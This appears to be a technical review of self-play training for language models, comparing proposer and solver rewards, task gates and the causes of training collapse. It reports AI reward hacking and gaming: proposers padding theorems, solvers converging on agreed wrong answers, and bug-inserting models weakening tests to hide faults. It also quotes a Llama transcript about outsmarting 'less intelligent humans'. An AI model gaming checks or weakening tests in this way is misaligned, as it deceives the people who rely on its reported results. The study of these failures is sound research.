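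For the first two types, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python calculates the output, so nobody has to supply an answer. A program passes the task gate only if it runs without errors, uses no packages on a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. When the solver has to find an input, the verifier runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that produces the required output. When the solver has to write a program, it sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half.

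One network served as both proposer and solver. The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. For each new task, the proposer received a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. At the end of each attempt, the solver received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already specialised for code. Its average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests. The mean of these two averages was 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on human-written problems.

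The method used no outside problems, but the Qwen model had already learned from much human-written code and text. Some of the tests also measure improvement poorly. The model scored 80.5% on the coding test HumanEval+ before self-play, which left little room to improve. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 problems represents just four more correct answers.

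Training the proposer accounted for a small part of the improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the overall score of the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 39.8% to 46.8%. The score still reached 45.4% when they trained only the solver, but it reached only 43.8% when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks. Variety in the tasks therefore mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

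*CompassPlay* repeated the experiment with the coding model and compared proposer rewards. Its reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The scores are averages from late in training over three coding tests and five mathematics tests.

| Proposer | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% | – |
| No proposer reward | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
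| 1 − p | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| Cosine with reference problems | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The 1 − p reward again added little. In mathematics it was no better than giving the proposer no reward, though that comparison used only one run. The cosine reward did better on both sets of tests but took a third more computation. At about 69 GPU-hours, its lead over 1 − p was 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The mathematics scores varied by almost 3 points between runs, so the evidence for the cosine reward is promising but limited.

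A more direct method trains a copy of the solver on each batch of tasks and measures how much the copy improves on the reference problems. *CompassPlay* tested a reimplementation of one such method, SOAR. Running SOAR for 20 rounds used 109 GPU-hours, which is more than the cosine reward used in 200 rounds, and SOAR's final scores were far lower.

### Inserting bugs and repairing them

Programs of a few lines are very different from the work of a software agent. In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model insert bugs into real code repositories and repair them. They gave the model each repository and the software needed to run it, but no bug descriptions or instructions for running the tests.

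The proposer works out how to run the tests, then breaks the program by removing code or undoing past changes. It also deletes or weakens some of the tests that would expose the bug. The solver receives the reverse of these test edits instead of a written description of the bug. The reversed edits show the tests its repair must pass.

The gate checks each bug by running the code. Enough tests must pass before the bug is added, and enough of those must fail afterwards. Weakening the tests must make some of the failing ones pass. Finally, the gate restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, that file played no part in the bug and the gate rejects the task. Because the original code passes the tests, every accepted bug has at least one known repair, much as each of Alice's tasks has a known solution.

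To stop the solver from cheating, the system deletes the repository's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before scoring a repair. Some failed repairs become new tasks, with the faulty repair left in place on top of the original bug. The resulting bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make more than a missing block of code does.

The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. An invalid bug earns the proposer −1. For a valid bug with solve rate p, it earns

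1 − 1.8p if 0 < p < 1, and −0.8 if p is 0 or 1.

For valid bugs, this reward is the *Absolute Zero* reward scaled and shifted, so it favours the same tasks. The solver's average reward is 2p − 1, and the two rewards add up to only 0.2p when p is between 0 and 1. One role therefore gains nearly as much as the other loses, as in Go, but here one role also writes the task.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a copy trained on the same repositories with human-written fault descriptions and tests. It did so even though both benchmarks describe faults in ordinary language and the self-play solver had practised only with tests.

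In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). These faults are unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the two models that Wei and colleagues compared started from the same checkpoint. But they make the absolute scores a poor guide to how well either model repairs software.

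Wei and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. Training only the proposer made the model worse at repairs. Training only the solver, on bugs from earlier self-play runs, helped less than training both. When the proposer was told only to insert a bug, it ended up making trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes worked best.

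Removing the reward for difficulty, so that the proposer earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, produced nearly as good a solver. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy number contains too little information for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard. The proposer still changed during training because it shared its parameters with an improving solver.

Sharing parameters may also carry a risk, because the same network learns both to repair software and to break it and hide the damage from the tests. The prompt specifies the model's role, but habits can spread between tasks. The benchmark scores measure only repairs, so they wouldn't show whether the model had become more likely to weaken a test in ordinary work.

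### Generating whole environments

An agent that files expenses or books travel needs both an instruction and a system to act on. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes entire environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a starting state, responds to the solver's actions and calculates the reward. An environment can be a puzzle with a single answer, a multi-turn game, or a database with tools for changing it.

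The proposer also writes a hint of a few sentences that gives the key idea but not the answer. The solver plays with and without the hint, and the difference between its average scores is called the *regret*. In one game, the average score rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it, a regret of 1. In another, it rose from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. A high regret shows that the task is possible and that the solver doesn't yet know how to do it unaided.

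Regret makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint. The difficulty part also discourages the proposer from raising the regret by leaving essential information out of the task and putting it in the hint, because the solver would then rarely win without the hint.

For the games, Liu and colleagues compared *SPADE* with training on two fixed collections. The same model wrote one before training began, and people built the other, which has 400 environments with adjustable difficulty. The figures are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

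| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Fixed, written by the model | Fixed, built by people | *SPADE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The largest gains were on puzzles, which resemble the games. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 18.3 points on mathematical puzzles but only about 1 point on each of two AIME competitions.

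Another version generated tool-use environments, each with three to five instructions that arrive one at a time. The largest model's score rose from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and by 5.7 and 3.6 points on two other tests. Liu and colleagues compared these results with the published scores of other systems, which used different data and sometimes different starting models, so these results are weaker evidence for self-play than the results on games.

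The two versions also reward the solver differently. In the tool-use environments, the solver gets a reward only if it completes every instruction. In the games, the proposer writes the scoring rule and is prompted to include partial rewards. The average number of different reward levels per game rose from 3.7 to 5.8 during training. A badly designed game can reward the solver more for collecting partial rewards than for winning, which can teach it to collect them instead of trying to win.

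Training the proposer mattered far more here than in the other two systems. When the proposer had documents to work from but no memory of past environments, the average score was 53.2 with a trained proposer and 40.5 with an untrained one, which is almost 10 points below the model's score before any training. Rewarding the proposer instead for games on which the solver's score differed from its recent average lowered the final score from 58.3 to 55.9. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates all of them.

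The difference may come partly from how much freedom the proposer has. In *Absolute Zero*, almost any program that runs makes a fair puzzle, and in Self-play SWE-RL the repositories and the gate already rule out most useless bugs. A *SPADE* proposer invents the rules, the starting state and the scoring, so it has many more ways to write a program that runs but is useless for training. The hint's own contribution is less certain. For the two smaller models, the measured regret was negative for long stretches, meaning the hints often made the solver do worse, yet both models improved.

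*GenEnv* trains a separate model to generate tasks for a 7-billion-parameter agent. Guo and colleagues report gains of up to 40.3 percentage points across five benchmarks. On a test of tool calls, their method did better than training on 3.3 times as much data written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent's tool calls must match the correct ones exactly, but its free-form answers are scored on similarity to a reference answer. A fluent answer with one wrong fact can still score well, so only the tool calls are checked reliably.

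### What ties the tasks to the target

Self-play systems need something to connect the proposer's tasks to the work the developer cares about, because a reward for difficulty contains no information about that work. The systems differ in what they use.

| System | What the proposer works from | How the system knows a task is possible |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Its own earlier tasks | Python has run the program |
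| Self-play SWE-RL | Real code repositories | The original code passes the tests |
| *SPADE* | Documents and earlier environments | It doesn't, but the reward favours tasks the solver sometimes completes |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | Its own earlier tasks, with reference problems in the reward | Python has run the program |

In *Absolute Zero*, nothing links the puzzles to the mathematics tests, and the improvement on those tests is a side effect of practice on code. Wei and colleagues doubt this can produce much improvement. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn everything about the language, but not what real codebases contain. Zhao and colleagues also report an odd passage in the Llama model's reasoning, where the model described its aim as outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One transcript can't show that self-play caused this, but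 nothing in the training discouraged it, because the reward depended only on the answers.

Documents make the proposed tasks more varied. The *SPADE* proposer receives a new passage each time, from a collection of 15,000 on mathematics and science for the games, or on code for the tool-use tasks. Without these passages, the average score fell from 58.3 to 53.5, and at one point the proposer wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row. But a passage determines only the subject of a game, so a game about physics may exercise a skill that has little to do with physics.

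Self-play tasks set in code repositories are closer to real work, because repairing an inserted bug is nearly the same as repairing a real one. The remaining difference is in which bugs the proposer chooses. Undoing past changes reduces this difference because it restores code that programmers once thought worth changing.

None of these systems trained on the target tasks, so the argument that extra tasks leave the best behaviour unchanged does not apply to them. That argument requires every target task to keep some weight in training. The systems' results show how well practice carries over to other tasks. A developer who has target tasks with a reliable verifier can mix them in, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues did, so that the final reward on those tasks still shapes the solver.

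Reference problems tie the proposer's tasks directly to the target work, even when the two are quite different. *CompassPlay* used 32 mathematics problems as its reference problems, while every practice task was about code. The reward favoured code puzzles that also helped with mathematics. The coding version needs solved examples of the target work, though only a few.

For theorems in Lean, *CompassPlay* used the solver's own proofs as references. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward was the cosine similarity between the gradients from the two proofs. Repeating the theorem is the surest way to match the gradient, and after 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies, many with only the names changed.

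Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original kept copies below 0.5% later in training. With this correction, the solver proved as many target theorems as with the 1 − p reward, using 40% less computation. But by the end of training the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323 theorems, and each reward was tested in only one run. Rewarding new wording alone did worse than 1 − p, because a theorem can look different without being useful practice. In the coding experiments, the proposer had no access to the reference problems, so it could not copy them and the reward needed no such correction.

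## Why self-play training collapses and what keeps it stable

Self-play systems often improve quickly for a few rounds and then stall or get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes this to proposers that drift towards trivial or impossible tasks. Other experiments have found more specific causes. The system can accept wrong answers as correct, the proposer can earn reward for difficulty that teaches nothing, and the solver's attempts can become too alike to give a training signal.

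### When the majority is wrong

*Absolute Zero* gets its answers by running Python, but most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's own votes instead. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train on mathematics questions, with no outside tasks or answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains against a frozen solver. It earns most for questions on which half of the solver's answers match the most common one, and less for questions worded like others in the batch.
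2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
3. The most common answer becomes the recorded answer. A question enters training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. The solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for each answer that matches the recorded one.

The filter removes questions on which fewer than three answers match, since these may be ambiguous, so it serves as a rough check on quality. Without it, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%. But the filter also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, where the majority is most likely to be right. If the solver gives the correct answer three times and the same wrong answer five times, the question passes the filter with the wrong answer recorded as correct, and training then makes the solver less likely to give the correct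 answer.

Huang and colleagues used Gemini to check the recorded answers for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 42.6% on mathematics before training.

| Round | Recorded answers that were correct | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% |

Accuracy was higher with GPT-4o as the reference, but it also fell, from 79% to 69% to 63% over the first three rounds. One reason is that the questions became harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's questions.

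Something besides wrong answers probably contributes to the drop in the fourth round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its recorded answers were correct, while the larger model was still improving when only 49% of its answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also narrows what it can do. When one network both wrote and answered the questions, its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its recorded answers were correct. The researchers think a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

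*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in another method that reuses a model's own answers as labels. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, and further rounds raised it little or lowered it.

For agents, the proposer can avoid voting by doing the task itself. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of proposer. The first wrote tasks from a description of the environment and took the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. The second acted in the environment, then based both the task and its correct outcome on what it had done. For the expense claim, it would file a claim and then write an instruction that the resulting record fulfils. The second kind produced better solvers in all three environments, but acting first may also have improved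 the tasks, so the gain may not come only from more accurate answers.

### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Is it better to improve the rewards or to filter the tasks? Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the two with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both roles. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The experiment varies three things:

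- **The solver's reward.** Under the truth reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches Python's output. Under the agreement reward, it earns the share of the group's 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If 12 attempts answer 7, each of them earns 0.75, whether or not 7 is right.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. Success means matching either Python's output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.
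- **The task gate.** When the gate is on, a program must run and give the same output twice. When it is off, any task in the right format gets through.

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a small language made for the experiment. The figures are accuracy on test problems of the same type.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Small language |
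|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 71% | 61% |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
| *Before training* | | | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every run with the gate learned, and every run without it collapsed. The third row is the most surprising, because accuracy rose from 14% to 67% even though neither role's reward depended on the true output. The gate only ensures that each program has one stable output, without revealing that output to the solver. Agreement can then favour the correct answer even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are scattered over many answers.

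Without the gate, the solver can easily maximize the agreement reward by giving the same answer on every attempt, regardless of the question. Within about 200 training steps, nearly all the solver's attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. All the attempts then earned the same reward, so training on those rewards could no longer correct the model.

The truth reward failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on Python's internal random ordering, decimal formatting, or side effects. Such programs have no single correct output, so the reward gave the solver little useful signal. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but its accuracy also fell well below where it started, so it probably learned something harmful from the training pool as well.

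Tests in the small language separate these two explanations. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, as in MAX(ADD(x, 3), y), and every valid expression has exactly one output. Solvers with the agreement reward still got worse without the gate, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause of that failure. Solvers with the truth reward stayed close to where they started, because the language already rules out ambiguous programs.

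Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was enough without the gate. This conclusion is too broad for the small language, where the truth reward alone prevented a collapse but produced no clear improvement. Each run in that language was tested on only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the gate's benefit over the truth reward alone is uncertain there.

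Giving the proposer access to correct answers sometimes made the solver collapse sooner. In Python, without the gate and with the agreement reward, this happened when the proposer's reward used Python's output instead of the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to settle on one answer. The proposer had no incentive to prevent this, since its reward is highest when the solver is always wrong.

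The evidence that giving the proposer access to the truth speeds up collapse is limited to one pair of runs. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 38% compared with 18%. But both runs got worse in both languages, so an accurate reward for the proposer doesn't protect a solver that is rewarded for agreement.

### How much a gate can leak

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues randomly let some failing tasks through. They did this with the combination in which neither role's reward depended on the truth.

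| Share of failing tasks admitted | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting Python's output | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 0.4% |

The training data gave a much clearer warning of the collapse than test accuracy did. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its actual accuracy in training jumped from 16 to 44 points. An average over several coding tests was even less informative than the accuracy in the table. At a 40% leak, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value, although the model could no longer do the task it was practising.

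Developers therefore need to monitor the tasks as well as the solver's scores. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses separate diagnostics to check whether the system rejects invalid tasks before the solver trains on them and whether the proposer keeps writing the same family of programs.

The share of invalid tasks in the training pool depends on both the leak rate and how many of the proposer's tasks fail the check. If half fail, a 20% leak makes about 17% of the admitted tasks invalid. If nine in ten fail, the same leak makes 64% of them invalid. A gate that works well at first can therefore stop working if the proposer gets worse. Pu and colleagues cite a study of training on fixed tasks in which training with a verifier that had up to 15% wrong labels recovered most of the performance achieved with a perfect one. Fixed tasks don't deteriorate in response to the verifier's mistakes, so that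 result is weak evidence about self-play.

In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failing tasks. Accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a run with a strict gate throughout. Letting through the same share from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point, so either the timing matters or results vary a lot from run to run.

A strict gate doesn't keep training productive forever, though. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. The solver learned quickly from new tasks for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Loosening the gate didn't help, because most new tasks were valid but at the wrong difficulty.

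The scoring rule for answers also has to be strict. *PhysEvolve* (2026) tested self-play on physics problems in which an answer earned more reward the closer it was to the correct one. On one type of problem, the solver's average reward was 0.373 although it never gave a correct answer in 100 rounds. It had learned safe answers that were often fairly close, such as predicting that an object started at rest.

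### Problems that are hard but useless

In formal mathematics, Lean removes the problem of wrong answers, but the proposer can still fill training with theorems that teach the solver nothing. Bailey, Wen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), in a long run on 3,323 hard theorems. Their solver and proposer both started as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover.

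In each round, the solver attempts every theorem eight times. For each theorem it has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler related one, which the solver also attempts eight times. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of any theorem, original or new, that it proved in at most half its attempts. The original theorems stay in training throughout.

A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores each new theorem and does not change during training:

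score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved theorem runs from 0 to 5, and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes an assumption that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, out of a maximum of 8. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by 1 minus the solve rate. The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round.

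After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover did with four attempts at each. But by then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had trained on its successes. The result shows how much a small model can improve by training on a fixed set of problems, but not that it is better than the DeepSeek prover at proving new theorems.

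Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of theorems proved so far and estimated that this share would level off 7% higher with self-play than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it made about twice as many attempts overall.

In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, the proposer produced far more theorems of suitable difficulty without the Guide, but the solver proved fewer of the original ones. The new theorems had become long lists of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, and the others only make the proof harder to find. Eventually more than 80% of the new theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long.

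This is reward hacking by the proposer, whose theorems met the reward's definition of useful difficulty without helping the solver. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about the same length as the originals.

The Guide had a fairly small effect on the solver. The estimated final share was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and estimates from random halves of the same run's data varied by about 1.1 points. Giving the proposer an unsolved theorem to work from mattered more. With neither an unsolved theorem nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

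Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the proposer untrained, which prevents it from learning to exploit its reward. This beat ordinary training but did worse than a trained proposer, even one without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the fixed proposer could write, which left little useful practice.

The Guide also depended on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. A developer in another field would have to find out how the proposer goes wrong there. For the expense claim, the proposer might add dozens of irrelevant emails to the inbox, making the task harder without requiring more skill with receipts.

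Repetitive tasks are harder to notice than needlessly complex ones. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of a proposer's tasks stops growing early in training, and that standard measures of wording don't detect this. Penalising similar wording can still help. When Huang and colleagues removed that penalty from *R-Zero*, the mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%.

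### A solver whose attempts are all alike

Reinforcement learning can make a solver's attempts more similar. If a solver has a 50% chance of proving each of 100 theorems on any attempt, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts at the same theorem will contain both successes and failures. If it instead always writes the same proof for a given theorem and is right on 50 of the 100, its average solve rate is still 50%, but every group contains only successes or only failures.

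The solver then has no training signal, and a proposer that is paid for intermediate difficulty earns nothing.

This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-relative method related to GRPO. The solver's entropy fell rapidly, and most solve rates moved to 0 or 1. The proposer couldn't learn from so few rewards, and the final result was about the same as CISPO without self-play. The Guide was active throughout this run, so a good relevance filter doesn't solve the problem.

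In the main experiment, the solver learned only from correct proofs of theorems that it proved at most half the time. Its entropy stayed stable, and the proposer could find theorems with a range of solve rates. The new theorems seemed to help keep the solver's attempts varied, since entropy fell when the solver trained the same way on the original theorems alone. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a group-relative method could also work if it included a reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

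### Tying invented bugs to real ones

Bailey and colleagues tied the proposer's tasks to unsolved theorems. Self-play for software repair needs a similar tie to real bugs, because tests can show that a program is broken but not that a programmer would ever make that mistake.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that inserts bugs into short Python programs and repairs them. With ordinary self-play, repairs improved at first but later got worse, especially on bugs that people had written. The bugs the model inserted became harder but less like real ones.

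Their remedy uses 900 reference bugs in two ways. The proposer earns extra reward when its edit resembles the closest reference edits, as measured by a model that turns code into lists of numbers. The solver also practises on some of the reference bugs, and it still earns reward only if its repair passes every test.

The table gives the share of bugs that each model repaired in one attempt, on the same 127 programming tasks for every source.

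| Source of the bugs | Ordinary self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model code edited by people | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen, 7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The remedy helped most with bugs from language models. On bugs written by people, the gain of 1.3 points equals about two of the 127 tasks. When all the reference bugs came from people, the score on human-written bugs rose to 67.5%, but the average over all sources was lower, at 34.4%. A developer therefore has to choose reference bugs that match the expected work.

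Each part of the remedy helped only slightly by itself. Practising on the reference bugs raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the reward for resemblance alone raised it to 30.9%. A solver that practised on the references but faced an untrained proposer reached only 27.9%, so access to 900 realistic examples doesn't explain the result. The method helped with as few as 50 examples.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ties bugs to real work by building them from 101 resolved issues in code repositories. The proposer starts with the repaired code and the issue description, and breaks the code again. The gate confirms that the code worked before the change, that the relevant tests now fail, and that the other designated tests still pass.

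Valid bugs were often useless for training. In a preliminary experiment, the solver tried to fix each of 63 bugs four times. It failed every time on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three, so 79.4% of the bugs gave no training signal. A second model, the Teacher, fixed 17 of those 47 bugs at least once.

In the full method, if the solver always fails to repair a bug and the Teacher succeeds at least twice in four attempts, the solver learns to imitate the Teacher's repairs. The solver then attempts the selected bugs again and trains with reinforcement learning on those it now repairs sometimes, but less often than the Teacher. The proposer earns a reward of 1 for each bug used in either imitation or reinforcement learning.

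The solver's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for ordinary self-play and 29.9% for ordinary self-play with demonstrations from the Teacher. The 1.8-point lead over self-play with demonstrations is modest evidence that choosing tasks by comparing the two models adds to the benefit of having a Teacher.

Using more real issues raised the limit only slightly. The score on SWE-bench Pro levelled off at 32.0% with 101 issues and reached 33.3% with 1,000. On a separate benchmark of terminal tasks, the score was lower with 1,000 issues (16.1%) than with 101 (17.5%).

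Choi and colleagues address a different weakness from Liang and colleagues. Rewarding bugs for resembling real ones discourages strange bugs, but a realistic bug can still be too hard to learn from. The Teacher's success shows that a bug can be repaired, but the bug may still be strange. Nobody has compared the methods on the same tasks. Choi and colleagues worked with single functions, so their result is weaker evidence about agents that have to find a bug somewhere in a large repository.

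### Tasks without an executable check

The gate in *Survive or Collapse* removed tasks without a definite answer, and its standard stayed the same during training. A language model can also reject ambiguous tasks, but if it shares the solver's training, its standard may change along with the solver's mistakes.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) studies a model that writes programs, decides which ones to accept, and trains on those. The paper proves that in the extreme case, where the model comes to give the same score to everything it is likely to write, its filter has exactly the same effect as no filter.

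*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a less extreme version in agents that search for information. The proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, which the solver must find by searching. No program can confirm that the recorded answer is correct, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the questions and answers against the documents after training.

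*False agreement* is the share of the solver's attempts that matched a wrong recorded answer. Over three rounds, it rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model. A wrong recorded answer can train the solver to repeat the mistake on a later question from the same document. If the proposer also repeats the mistake, the match counts as a success and affects the proposer's reward.

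Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model answered each question three times with the document and three times without it, and the question entered training only if the two majority answers agreed. In the second, they split the documents into two halves, trained an extra solver on each, and used the solver trained on one half to score the proposer on questions from the other. The main solver still trained on both halves.

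| Remedy | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Search score, 4B | Search score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Gate of model votes | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Solver trained on other documents | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

A separate solver was not enough by itself. In a test on 3,000 saved questions, dividing the questions at random left false agreement at 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions from the same document could fall in both halves. Dividing them by document instead reduced these rates to 0.4% and 0.1%.

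Here the voting gate achieved little and changing the source of the proposer's reward achieved much more, so the conclusion that the gate matters more than the reward doesn't carry over directly. The damage was also milder than in Python without a gate. Even with no remedy, the two models' scores rose slightly from 38.4% and 40.9% before training, though three rounds may be too few to show a later collapse. In both experiments, the effective remedy was a check that had not been trained on the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

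A fixed model can meet part of this requirement. *SCOPE* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended questions about documents and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the gate. Without the gate, the proposer wrote generic tasks unrelated to the documents. A frozen model can't acquire the solver's new mistakes, but it keeps its original ones, and the proposer can learn to exploit them.

Advice on whether to enter a market is even harder to check. A gate could confirm that the proposer's question is clear and that the documents are relevant to it, but not which recommendation is right. Yu and colleagues point out that the proposer's reward then loses its meaning, because there is no success rate to judge difficulty by. A developer could measure agreement among the solver's attempts instead of success, and could again use solvers trained on different documents. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge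 that such solvers can still share errors from their original training. For example, if they all overestimate demand in new markets, they will agree on bad advice.

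## Paying for subgoals when the outcome can be checked

A program that can check a finished task can often check parts of it too. For example, the program that compares a submitted expense claim with the correct record could also count how many of the four receipts the agent attached. A developer who rewards such subgoals gives up the fixed final reward, but the agent can then learn from failed attempts, and the original check still measures how many tasks it finishes.

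The gain is largest where the agent almost never succeeds. In the task with six subgoals and even odds at each, 88% of groups of eight rollouts give no signal under the terminal reward. Suppose each rollout instead earns the share of subgoals it reached. A group then gives no signal only if all eight rollouts stop at the same point, which happens with probability

Σⱼ qⱼ⁸,

where qⱼ is the probability that a rollout reaches exactly j subgoals. This comes to about 0.4%. With twelve subgoals it is still about 0.4%, although the terminal reward alone would leave 99.8% of groups without a signal.

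With partial credit, an agent learns the early parts of a task first, the reverse of the order in a reverse curriculum. At first, only one rollout in 32 gets as far as attempting the sixth subgoal, so the agent mostly learns the early ones. As it improves at those, more rollouts reach the later ones. The developer doesn't have to choose starting points or restore a half-finished environment, but does need a check for every subgoal and has to decide how much reward each one earns.

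### Counting points from a reference solution

Fu and colleagues' progressive point matching takes its subgoals from one reference solution per task. For competition mathematics, a language model reads the solution and writes 6 to 12 *points*, which are statements that a reader could mark yes or no. The last point is always the final answer. In a word problem about schools, for instance, the points include expressing the total as x + 8, using the given total of 11, and concluding that x is 3.

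During training, the method cuts each rollout into four chunks. A second language model judges how many points the rollout has reached by the end of each chunk, and the chunk earns the increase. If φ(s) is the number of points reached in state s, a chunk that takes the agent from s to s′ earns

φ(s′) − φ(s).

These rewards telescope, so a rollout's total is simply the number of points it has reached at the end.

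Like a bonus for each subgoal, this count alone could penalize a shortcut. A right answer that matched only the last of six points would score 1, while a failed attempt that matched the first five would score 5. Fu and colleagues therefore draw a graph of which points depend on which, and also count a point as reached once the agent has reached every point that depends on it. Applied backward from the answer, this rule credits all the earlier points, so a correct answer scores 6 and the agent is free to find a better route than the reference.

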